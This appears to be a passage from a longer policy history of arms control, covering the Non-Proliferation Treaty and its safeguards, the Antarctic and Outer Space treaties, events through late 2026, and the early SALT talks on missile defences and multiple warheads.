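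Other evidence suggests that the collusion was loose. The rivals had agreed to restrain their friends, but the United States made exceptions when a friend was useful enough against the Soviet Union. In February 1969 President Nixon directed his officials not to press other governments to join the treaty, naming West Germany in particular. Later that year he appears to have accepted an Israeli bomb as long as Israel neither tested nor announced it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington waived sanctions against Pakistan, which was working on a bomb, because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance.

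### What the other states asked for

The superpowers could not make a hundred governments sign their joint draft of August 1967, which would have bound non-nuclear states permanently and required almost nothing of nuclear states. Over the next ten months, other governments obtained several changes.

Mexico led the demand for stronger promises on technology and disarmament. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits states that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and doesn't require the negotiations to succeed, because neither superpower would accept such terms.

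Italy, backed by West Germany, objected to a permanent treaty. The final text provides for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it, and for reviews every five years before then. According to Koremenos, a limited term suited governments that couldn't yet tell how the treaty would affect them. A party may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

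Industrial states complained that inspections would burden West German and Japanese firms but not their American competitors. In December 1967 Johnson offered to open American civil plants to IAEA inspection, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. The offers gave the agency little useful information, since both countries were free to make bombs elsewhere, but they made the treaty easier to defend in Bonn and Tokyo.

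India, which had helped to lead the campaign for a more balanced text, refused to sign the treaty. It wanted firmer commitments from the nuclear states and protection against China. The treaty also recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so if India later tested a bomb, it could join only by giving the bomb up. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British nuclear policy research group BASIC, still describes the treaty as an exchange that ties disarmament to peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards. This reading is compatible with the collusion account, because the superpowers first made a deal between themselves and then persuaded other states to accept it, mostly with promises that the superpowers could interpret later.

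The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 62 states signed on 1 July. Seven weeks later Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion held up American ratification, and the Senate did not approve the treaty until March 1969. The negotiators had finished just before relations worsened, as they had with the IAEA's statute, which was signed within days of the Soviet intervention in Hungary. Both crises delayed or embarrassed the rivals but did not change their minds. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, although West Germany ratified it only in 1975 and Japan only in 1976.

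### How the regime grew

Amending the treaty is close to impossible. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. No amendment has passed. Governments have instead strengthened the regime through separate agreements, usually after a failure exposed a weakness.

The first task after 1970 was to turn Article III into working rules. An IAEA committee did this in under a year, far faster than the agency had produced its earlier rules. The resulting model agreement, INFCIRC/153, is the basis of comprehensive safeguards. A state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts, take measurements and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect in good time if a "significant quantity" goes missing. The agency sets this quantity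 at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, ships 990 and ends with 55. It should have 60, so 5 kilograms appear to be missing. If its measurements are accurate only to about 1 per cent of what passes through, the error could be 10 kilograms. Inspectors could not tell from the figures alone whether someone had taken the 5 kilograms or nothing was missing. This is why they also rely on cameras and seals, and why large reprocessing plants are harder to inspect than reactors, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

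West Germany, Japan and other industrial states had insisted on limits to inspections to protect their companies. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but for twenty years it concentrated on checking whether declared material was still there.

India exposed a different weakness in May 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India had not broken the treaty, because it had not signed it. In 1975 the main suppliers of nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London. France took part although it was outside the treaty. The suppliers agreed to attach common conditions to their exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and they published their guidelines in 1978.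 The group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, also let the superpowers cooperate without asking other states for permission. Many developing countries thought the group broke the promise in Article IV.

Iraq then showed how little inspectors could learn from a state's own declarations. It had ratified the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers under a UN resolution found a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had used electromagnetic separation, an American method from the Second World War that most experts considered obsolete. After invading Kuwait, it had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to extract the uranium between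 inspections.

The agency's board soon reaffirmed its right to special inspections and tried to use it in North Korea in 1993, after chemical samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the discrepancy, but detection could not force a determined government to comply.

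In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires states to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places. A state reports its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared enrichment. The protocol is voluntary, and by the end of 2023 it was in force in about 140 states. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme.

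Founding the regime early helped with all of this, even though the founding text was weak, because each reform built on an existing agency and an existing obligation. But governments acted after India's explosion and the discovery in Iraq. The founders had accepted limits on inspections to get industrial countries to sign, and Iraq had two decades to learn where inspectors would not look and to exploit those limits.

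### The vote to make it permanent

The treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, while Indonesia and some other non-aligned states preferred renewable fixed terms, which would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. The treaty required only a majority to decide the matter, and Canada gathered more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension. South Africa, which had recently dismantled six nuclear weapons, helped arrange a compromise. On 11 May the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, including a promise to complete a test ban by 1996. The conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

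The timing helped, because the Cold War had ended and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But the non-nuclear states had given up their strongest means of pressure, the threat to let the treaty lapse, and what they received in return was not legally binding in the same way. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone does not exist, and the 2015 review failed because of a dispute over a conference to discuss it. The treaty's limited duration helped to found it, as the theory of such limits would predict, but the parties renewed it with its provisions unchanged and improved mainly the promises around it.

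### How many bombs the treaty prevented

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine nuclear-armed states with a total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025.

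| State | First test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Founding party |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Founding party |
| Britain | 1952 | Founding party |
| France | 1960 | Joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 |
| Israel | No confirmed test | Never joined |

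The comparison with Kennedy's fear is weaker evidence than it looks. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so his number was partly a warning. Besides signing this treaty, governments banned most tests, controlled exports and gave guarantees to allies. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American campaign group, goes further than Kennedy and credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with averting a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states. Nobody can know whether that world would have come about, and many of the countries on lists of potential nuclear states had the industry to build a bomb but little wish for one.

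More tellingly, the table shows that no state has tested its first bomb while bound by the treaty as a non-nuclear party. States that wanted one badly enough stayed out or left. Critics conclude that states joined because they did not want the bomb, and that the treaty merely recorded their choice. Sweden, for example, had considered building nuclear weapons in the 1950s but had largely abandoned the idea before it signed.

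Selection of this kind could make a treaty with no effect look highly effective. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 80 have little interest in the bomb and a 1 per cent chance each of starting a weapons programme in a given decade, while the other 20 are interested and have a 25 per cent chance each. All 80 uninterested states join the treaty, as do 5 of the interested ones. Even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, only about 2.4 per cent of members will start programmes, against 25 per cent of outsiders. A researcher who compared only these two rates would conclude that membership cut the risk by nine-tenths.

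Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this distortion in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of committing to treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such obligations, and adjusted for this when comparing parties with non-parties. Ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it can't fully answer the critics. A government's general attitude to treaties is an imperfect guide to how much it wants nuclear weapons, and so few states have started weapons programmes that a handful of cases can strongly affect the result.

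The treaty may also have shaped what states wanted. Many governments were content without a bomb only if their neighbours had none, and inspections helped to reassure them. West Germany and Japan took years to ratify, which suggests that they were still undecided. Once they had joined, starting a weapons programme would have meant breaking a public commitment while under inspection. Nicholas Miller finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has also deterred states that depend on the United States. The treaty supported this threat by providing a shared standard for deciding who deserved punishment.

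Several parties violated the treaty by running secret weapons programmes. Iraq and Libya failed to build a bomb, but North Korea succeeded. On this evidence, the treaty probably stopped some undecided states and slowed some determined ones. Its own effect is hard to measure because the great powers that backed it also offered security guarantees and threatened sanctions.

### The regime in late 2026

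The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but three had never failed in a row before. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Its obligations remain in force whether or not a review conference reaches agreement.

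The immediate obstacle to consensus at the 2026 Review Conference was a dispute over Iran. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and gone to war with it again on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

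The American delegate then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving future reviews. Russia and China objected at the closing meeting, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says Iran joined them in blocking the proposal. The superpowers had brought a common text to reluctant smaller states in the 1960s, but this time the great powers could not agree even on procedure.

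Mark Goodman, in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), observes that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the last three conferences, and argues that future conferences should not focus on such issues. That would make agreement easier, but the parties were divided over much else. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm institute argues in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) that blaming Iran conceals the draft's shortcomings. The United Nations records that the last version no longer called for a successor to New START, the treaty that had capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February. The draft also omitted concerns about nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries, a subject Rusk and Gromyko had left unmentioned in 1966, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons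 indefinitely. Non-nuclear states had feared in 1995 that the extension would be taken to allow this.

Safeguards in Iran have largely stopped. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other nuclear facilities. That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In a 13 November report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

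Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The location of that uranium is now uncertain. It contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities". Most of the enrichment needed to reach 90 per cent is already done, because a plant must remove about 988 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to reach 60 per cent and only 4 more to reach 90. The agency knows of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected and, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, cannot locate exactly.

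Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack. This is the exposure problem that Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq, but it is more severe here because the United States and Israel have already bombed safeguarded plants. Iranian leaders can argue that an inspector's report would help their enemies choose targets. The agency can reply that without inspections nobody can rule out a bomb programme, which is the reason Washington gives for its threats. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty. Members of parliament had already introduced a withdrawal bill in March. Iran remains a party for now and officially says it does not want nuclear weapons.

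On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. In its two-sentence nuclear passage, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin conceded that the statement was not ambitious and would not force any country to comply.

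China has little reason to accept limits. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three could take smaller steps, such as agreeing to warn each other of missile launches, and says these would count as progress towards the promise in Article VI.

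NTI warns that the political conditions that produced the treaty no longer exist and that governments would find its institutions extremely hard to rebuild. One of those conditions appears to survive, since all three powers still say in the Shenzhen declaration that they want to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, though, each superpower could contribute by restraining its own allies. Iran's enrichment is a harder case, because the United States has treated Iran as an enemy and bombed it, and neither Russia nor China has the leverage over it that Washington had over West Germany.

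## Antarctica and outer space, 1957–1967

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 closed the continent to military activity, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both before either had stationed weapons in those places, whereas the nuclear talks always concerned weapons that at least one side already had. Both times the rivals finished within months of opening formal talks, which looks like good evidence that acting early is easier.

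### Frozen claims and open stations

The danger in Antarctica was a dispute over territory. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and Britain's claim covered all of Argentina's and most of Chile's. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, but they recognised nobody else's and reserved the right to make their own. During the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957–58, scientists from twelve countries worked in Antarctica. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments to negotiate a treaty. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw over the Ice* reported his warning that the continent might otherwise become a source of "political rivalries".

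Preparatory talks took nearly 18 months, according to The Antarctic Sun. In May 1959 American officials still did not know whether the Soviet embassy would agree to a date for the conference. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* lists four U.S. conditions for signing: peaceful use only, an effective American right to inspect everything, a freeze on the legal position of all claims, and freedom of research. The conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959, and the twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December.

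The Antarctic Treaty left territorial claims unresolved. While it is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica counts for or against a claim. Building another station therefore no longer strengthened a country's legal position, which removed a reason to compete in building them. Governments that claimed territory and governments that rejected every claim could both sign without giving up their positions.

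Countries friendly to the United States obtained one of the Antarctic Treaty's strictest clauses, which bans all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste in Antarctica. The United States had wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions there for scientific purposes. According to *Cold Calculations*, a history of the dispute, neighbouring countries feared the effects on their own people, and by mid-November Argentina refused to accept any treaty that did not settle the matter.

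The inspection clause went further than anything the IAEA had. The text published by the United Nations lets each of the twelve signatories name its own citizens as observers, with "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". IAEA inspectors usually had to give a week's notice. Soviet delegates accepted the clause while resisting safeguards in Vienna and on-site inspections for a nuclear test ban. A news report in Papers Past called the arrangement the world's first international inspection system and said many diplomats saw it as a hopeful sign for disarmament.

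That hope was misplaced, since a dispute over inspections blocked a full test ban four years later. Coe and Vaynman's account explains why Moscow could accept inspections in Antarctica but not at home. An observer at a research station learns nothing that would help an enemy attack the Soviet Union, so the exposure problem barely arose. The Antarctic inspections therefore gave Soviet leaders no reason to drop their objection to opening their own territory.

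### Bombs above the atmosphere

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, no law governed space, and lawyers disagreed over whether to write some quickly. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes one group who wanted prohibitions at once, citing the failure to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Their opponents wanted to wait until more facts were known. Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, compared early space law to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Loftus Becker of the State Department saw another advantage in waiting. No government had objected when satellites passed overhead, so custom was already creating a right of overflight, which the United States would need for its spy satellites.

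Meanwhile the American and Soviet militaries tested nuclear weapons in space. In the Starfish Prime test on 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The blast put out street lamps in Hawaii. Electrons from it became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damaged at least six satellites, including four American satellites, one Soviet satellite and Britain's first. In October a Soviet test over Kazakhstan knocked out some 560 kilometres of telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

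Kennedy worried that further nuclear tests in space would endanger American astronauts and the Moon programme. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited these tests, after the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out nine and seen the damage to their own equipment.

Neither country had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. American analysts had mostly dismissed the idea since 1946. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and needs a rocket to bring it down. It would also have cost more and been less accurate than a missile launched from a silo or submarine. Buono records that in 1955 the National Security Council called satellites "a poor choice for the purpose". Some strategists disagreed. The US Air Force studied orbital weapons for years, and Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, thought a few bombs in orbit might make a surprise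 attack less tempting.

In the spring of 1962 Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. Kennedy's advisers recommended rejecting it because it did not provide for inspections. He asked whether a simple declaration might still serve American interests if each side monitored the other by its own means. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, that the ban would set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and that the Soviet Union could use it to develop such weapons secretly. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October. Two weeks later, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet diplomats refused the offer unless the United States also gave up its bases in Europe and Asia.

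They dropped that condition within a year. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Garthoff said the United States would not insist on inspection, and Gromyko soon made a public offer. On 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

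Orbital weapons had changed little in those eleven months, so their novelty cannot explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind. The missile crisis had frightened both governments. Moscow was also getting useful pictures from its own spy satellites, and by the summer of 1963 it had largely stopped objecting to American ones.

### What Article IV bans

The resolution was not legally binding. In early 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon, and American officials wanted a treaty before anyone landed there and claimed territory. President Johnson proposed one in May. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted similar drafts in June, with some passages copied word for word from the Antarctic Treaty and earlier UN resolutions. They signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force that October.

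Article IV contains the limits on weapons.

| Activity | Position under Article IV |
|---|---|
| Placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth | Banned |
| Putting such weapons on the Moon or another celestial body, or stationing them elsewhere in space | Banned |
| Military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Banned |
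| Sending a nuclear-armed ballistic missile through space to a target on Earth | Allowed |
| Conventional weapons in orbit | Allowed |
| Military satellites for spying, communications or navigation | Allowed |

The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2024) says the term commonly covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept everything they were using or expected to need, and India called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous". President William Tubman of Liberia proposed halting space exploration for up to ten years so that humanity could reflect on what it was doing.

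On the Moon, parties may visit each other's installations if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. The United States had asked for access at all times, as in Antarctica. It accepted the weaker rule when the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any country hosting another state's satellite-tracking station offer the same access to all states.

The treaty does not provide for inspection in orbit because neither side wanted it. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*. Inspectors would have seen the spy satellites both governments relied on. Checking payloads before launch would have let foreigners into launch sites, where they would have seen rockets closely related to Soviet missiles.

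In 1966 the Joint Chiefs warned that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a bomb. The administration conceded that a few disguised weapons might escape notice, but argued that a single one would not upset the balance between the superpowers. A useful force would need many weapons and much supporting activity, which would be very hard to hide.

Coe and Vaynman's formula helps explain this confidence, because the chance of detection it requires depends on how much a cheater would gain. In the earlier example of a state that arms quickly (*λ* = 0.3, *S* = 10, *k* = 1), reducing the gain *G* from 30 to 13 lowers the required chance of detection from 71 per cent to zero. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how rivals can do without inspectors when the forbidden weapon offers little advantage.

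### A weapon that almost orbited

The Soviet Union soon tested the treaty's wording with the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), a missile it had been working on since 1961. FOBS would put a warhead briefly into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. It could fly at about 200 kilometres, while an ordinary long-range missile climbs 1,000 kilometres or more. It could also approach from the south, while American radars covered the route over the North Pole. Its first fully successful flight took place two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the treaty.

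Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, disclosed the tests in November 1967 and said they did not violate the treaty. The test vehicles had carried no warheads and had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not forbid developing a weapon. State Department officials objected privately that the text did not require a full orbit for a violation. They were right about the wording, since Article IV bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit and sets no minimum number of circuits.

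The administration overruled them, and the State Department later maintained that even a test with a live warhead would have been lawful, because the treaty prohibited only weapons kept in orbit for longer periods. The Space Review attributes this lenient reading largely to the need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington valued more than a strict ban on a weak weapon.

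The Soviet Union stopped testing FOBS in 1971. A 1991 Russian military report cited by Buono suggests that the programme slowed because the United States had no effective missile defence for it to evade. That explanation gives the treaty little role, although a report written twenty years later may omit some of what Soviet leaders considered.

### Early, or merely unimportant?

Critics have called the Outer Space Treaty low-hanging fruit, arguing that the superpowers gave up a poor way of delivering nuclear weapons because they already had better ones. American officials said much the same to reassure the Senate in 1967. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defence, testified that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit a small number of bombs but that this would pose no significant threat.

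Buono thinks this explanation is too simple. He points to opposition from the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs, and to disputes that stalled the talks in August 1966. He also argues that orbital bombs were politically damaging because many people believed space should be free of war. But the hardest disputes were about tracking stations and visits to the Moon, and the ban on weapons in orbit caused little trouble. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the American delegates quickly agreed to extend the treaty to all of space, which interfered with none of their plans. Civilian officials had also rejected orbital bombs before the treaty. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force even to consider them in its plans. Moral feeling may have made the decision easier, but it did not make the United States give up a weapon it wanted.

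Comparing space technologies supports the critics. In 1963 spy satellites and long-range missiles were also new, and anti-satellite weapons were newer still. The superpowers exempted all three from restrictions because they expected to use them, so newness alone was not enough to make a ban easy. In Antarctica the rivals gave up bases that would have done little for either side's security, since they could threaten each other far more effectively from elsewhere.

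Early action still helped in some respects. The Joint Chiefs feared that orbital weapons would improve, so the weapons' future value was uncertain, as Young's veil of uncertainty requires. If the Soviet Union had already been keeping warheads in orbit, a ban would have meant removing them against the wishes of the officers who operated them. The Moon negotiations may also show the value of acting early. In 1967, two years before astronauts landed there, both powers gave up any right to claim lunar territory. By 1979, when governments drew up a treaty on sharing the Moon's resources, both insisted on their right to exploit those resources, and the agreement failed. But the later treaty would also have required more of them, so delay may not have been the cause.

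Both treaties came early in the development of the activities they banned, but well after the US-Soviet rivalry had begun. Diplomats negotiated the Antarctic Treaty a year after Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin, although *Time* described the international climate as unusually warm when the conference opened. The Outer Space Treaty came during the Vietnam War, and Dean Rusk wanted it concluded quickly to show that the superpowers could still cooperate.

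The two treaties are too few to show how often pre-emptive bans succeed, but they suggest that these two succeeded mostly because the weapons had little military value. Acting early mattered mainly because it kept such weapons from gaining defenders before they could become more valuable.

### The treaty in 2026

The Antarctic Treaty had 56 parties by 2023 (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023), and its freeze on territorial claims remains in force. The Outer Space Treaty had 115 parties by June 2024. Nobody is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit, but since February 2024 American officials have accused Russia of developing one to destroy satellites, which Russia denies.

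In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said he was "very concerned" about reports that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon (Broadband Breakfast, *U.S. Space Command Leader Concerned Russia Developing a Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon*, 2026). A later report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, with information current to July, states that Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon. An explosion could disable or degrade thousands of satellites (UA.News, *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons*).

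On 23 November German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, called Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, relays their claim that Russia built it several years ago and keeps it near Moscow. The Kremlin dismissed the reports. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, would neither confirm nor deny them, according to UNN's *NATO chief vows defence against space threat after Russian nuclear satellite reports* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Disrupt GPS and Electricity for Millions* (2026) notes that the reports do not establish that Russia has deployed anything.

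Launching a nuclear-armed satellite into a lasting orbit would plainly breach Article IV, but building one on the ground would not if McNamara's reading still holds. In September the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said the United States already has unspecified "orbital weapons for controlling space". Article IV does not cover these weapons if they are conventional.

The alleged Russian weapon undermines the reasoning that made the ban acceptable without inspection. In 1967 a missile was a better way to attack a city than a bomb in orbit, so one bomb in orbit hardly mattered. Armies and economies now depend on satellites, and a single explosion could do enormous damage to a country with thousands of them. A rival with far fewer might accept its own losses. The Straits Times' *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite* (2026) mentions Starlink, the American internet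 network used by Ukrainian troops, as a possible target. The Starfish Prime nuclear test damaged satellites in 1962, when far fewer were in orbit.

Detection has improved since the Joint Chiefs complained about it. *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, published by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, describes an expert meeting where several participants said that sensors could distinguish a nuclear weapon in orbit from a nuclear power source. This would depend on the sensor's distance from the object and the object's shielding. Gleason (2024) argues that governments have often blamed verification when politics did more to stall arms control in space. Better sensors might expose a Russian bomb in orbit, but the treaty provides no inspectors to investigate it and no procedure for making Russia bring it down.

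## Missile defences and multiple warheads, 1967–1972

The United States and the Soviet Union had given up weapons in Antarctica and in orbit that neither much wanted, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which they opened in November 1969, covered two weapons that at least one of them did want. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets a single missile strike several targets. In May 1972 the talks produced a treaty that limited ABM systems and an accompanying agreement on missiles that did not limit MIRVs. The same governments discussed both weapons in the same talks, so rivalry alone cannot explain why they limited only one.

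### Shields and many-headed missiles

An ABM system tracks warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. The interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads because they could not be sure of a direct hit. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to hit back after an attack, and a missile defence could weaken that ability. It was most useful to the side that fired first, because a defence too weak to stop 1,000 missiles might still stop most of the few dozen left to an enemy whose silos had already been hit.

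A country could respond to its rival's missile defence by aiming more warheads at it. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that in the late 1960s American planners assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of their land-based force, to Soviet ABM sites.

A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases them one by one on different courses. Some earlier missiles also had several warheads but scattered them around a single target. In June 1969 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Nixon that one large American interceptor could destroy all three warheads from a Soviet missile of the scattering type. No single interceptor could destroy all the warheads from an American missile with MIRVs, according to the State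 Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

MIRVs also made a first strike against land-based missiles more effective. Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and that a warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Two warheads per silo would then destroy 91 per cent of the silos attacked. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 will destroy about 455 enemy missiles and have none left against the other 545. If each missile has three warheads, the attacker can fire 667, destroy about 910 and keep 333 against the remaining 90. These numbers are invented, and they leave out missile submarines, which would have survived and could have retaliated. But the example shows why land-based MIRVs give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

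Work on each technology encouraged work on the other. In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American archives, Kieninger (2016) finds that President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965 partly as a hedge against Soviet defences. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles.

### What three years of delay did

The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the mid-1960s. In December 1966 Johnson proposed talks on freezing both defensive and offensive weapons. He pressed the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, on this at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, but Kosygin kept changing the subject. Kosygin had no authority to bargain, and his colleagues wanted to catch up with the United States first. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, and American officials expected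 the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by mid-1968.

In January 1967, before anyone had flight-tested a MIRV, State Department officials proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs insisted that such a ban needed on-site inspections.

Kosygin wrote on 21 June 1968 that he was ready for more concrete discussions. The United States carried out its first MIRV flight test on 16 August. Days later, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the United States postponed the talks. Raymond Garthoff, who helped prepare them, later argued that Johnson and Dean Rusk would have been willing to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and ABM systems. Their written instructions left open such a ban but did not propose it.

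The Non-Proliferation Treaty had already been signed when the invasion came, but these talks had not begun, and the delay was damaging because the tests continued. Nixon took office in January 1969 and did not open exploratory talks until November. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more for the following year.

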